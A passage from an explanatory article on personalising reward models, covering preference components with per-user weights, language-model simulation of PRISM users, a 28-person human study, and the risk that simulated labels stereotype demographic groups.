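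reward for person i = λ₁ × component 1 + λ₂ × component 2 + …

One component might be brevity and another formality. The method learns the components from many people's choices and can then estimate a new person's weights (the λs) from only 5 to 20 answers. Picking the questions likely to be most informative cut the number needed from over 40 to 15 in one test.

Learning the components requires several people to judge the same responses, but PRISM participants wrote their own prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had a language model role-play participants and add 50 simulated preferences per prompt. A language model also judged the results, and with ten answers from each new user, it preferred the personalised responses to ordinary ones 80% of the time.

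This shows that the method can learn the simulator's preferences quickly, which is a useful test of the algorithm, but not that those preferences match real people's. Suppose a simulator picks response A for only 20% of younger people when 60% of them prefer it. A reward model that learns to choose the other response for younger people will be right 80% of the time in a simulated test and 40% of the time with real people. Its test score would be higher still if the simulator stereotyped more consistently.

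Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a small test with 28 volunteers. The components came from a second simulated dataset, in which each user had two simple traits, such as preferring short replies. After giving 15 answers each, the volunteers preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57–77%). Simulated users in that dataset preferred them 83% of the time after ten answers and 85% after 20. The two tests aren't identical, but the human result is probably a better guide to the benefit. It also shows that components learned from simulated preferences can be useful when real people supply the weights.

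The two projects' results on prompting seem to conflict. The role-played PRISM users preferred prompted responses to ordinary ones 62% of the time, while real participants in PRISM-X liked the prompted chatbot least. But GPT-4o also ranked that chatbot last after its own conversations, so differences in the prompts and models may explain the conflict better than the difference between real and simulated users.

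### Fine-tuning the simulator

A developer can also train the simulator on people's choices before it produces any labels. Kirk and colleagues point to HumanLM, a 2026 method that uses reinforcement learning to make simulated users behave more like real people. This training could correct errors that no flip rate describes, such as consistently wrong predictions of what older people like, and the improved simulator can then label new comparisons.

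However, the simulator may learn individuals' habits rather than anything general about their groups, as Orlikowski and colleagues' model did. The developer should therefore test it on new people from every group and compare the gaps between groups as well as accuracy. If the most accurate simulator always gives each group's most common answer, a reward model trained on its labels will learn that everyone in a group agrees.
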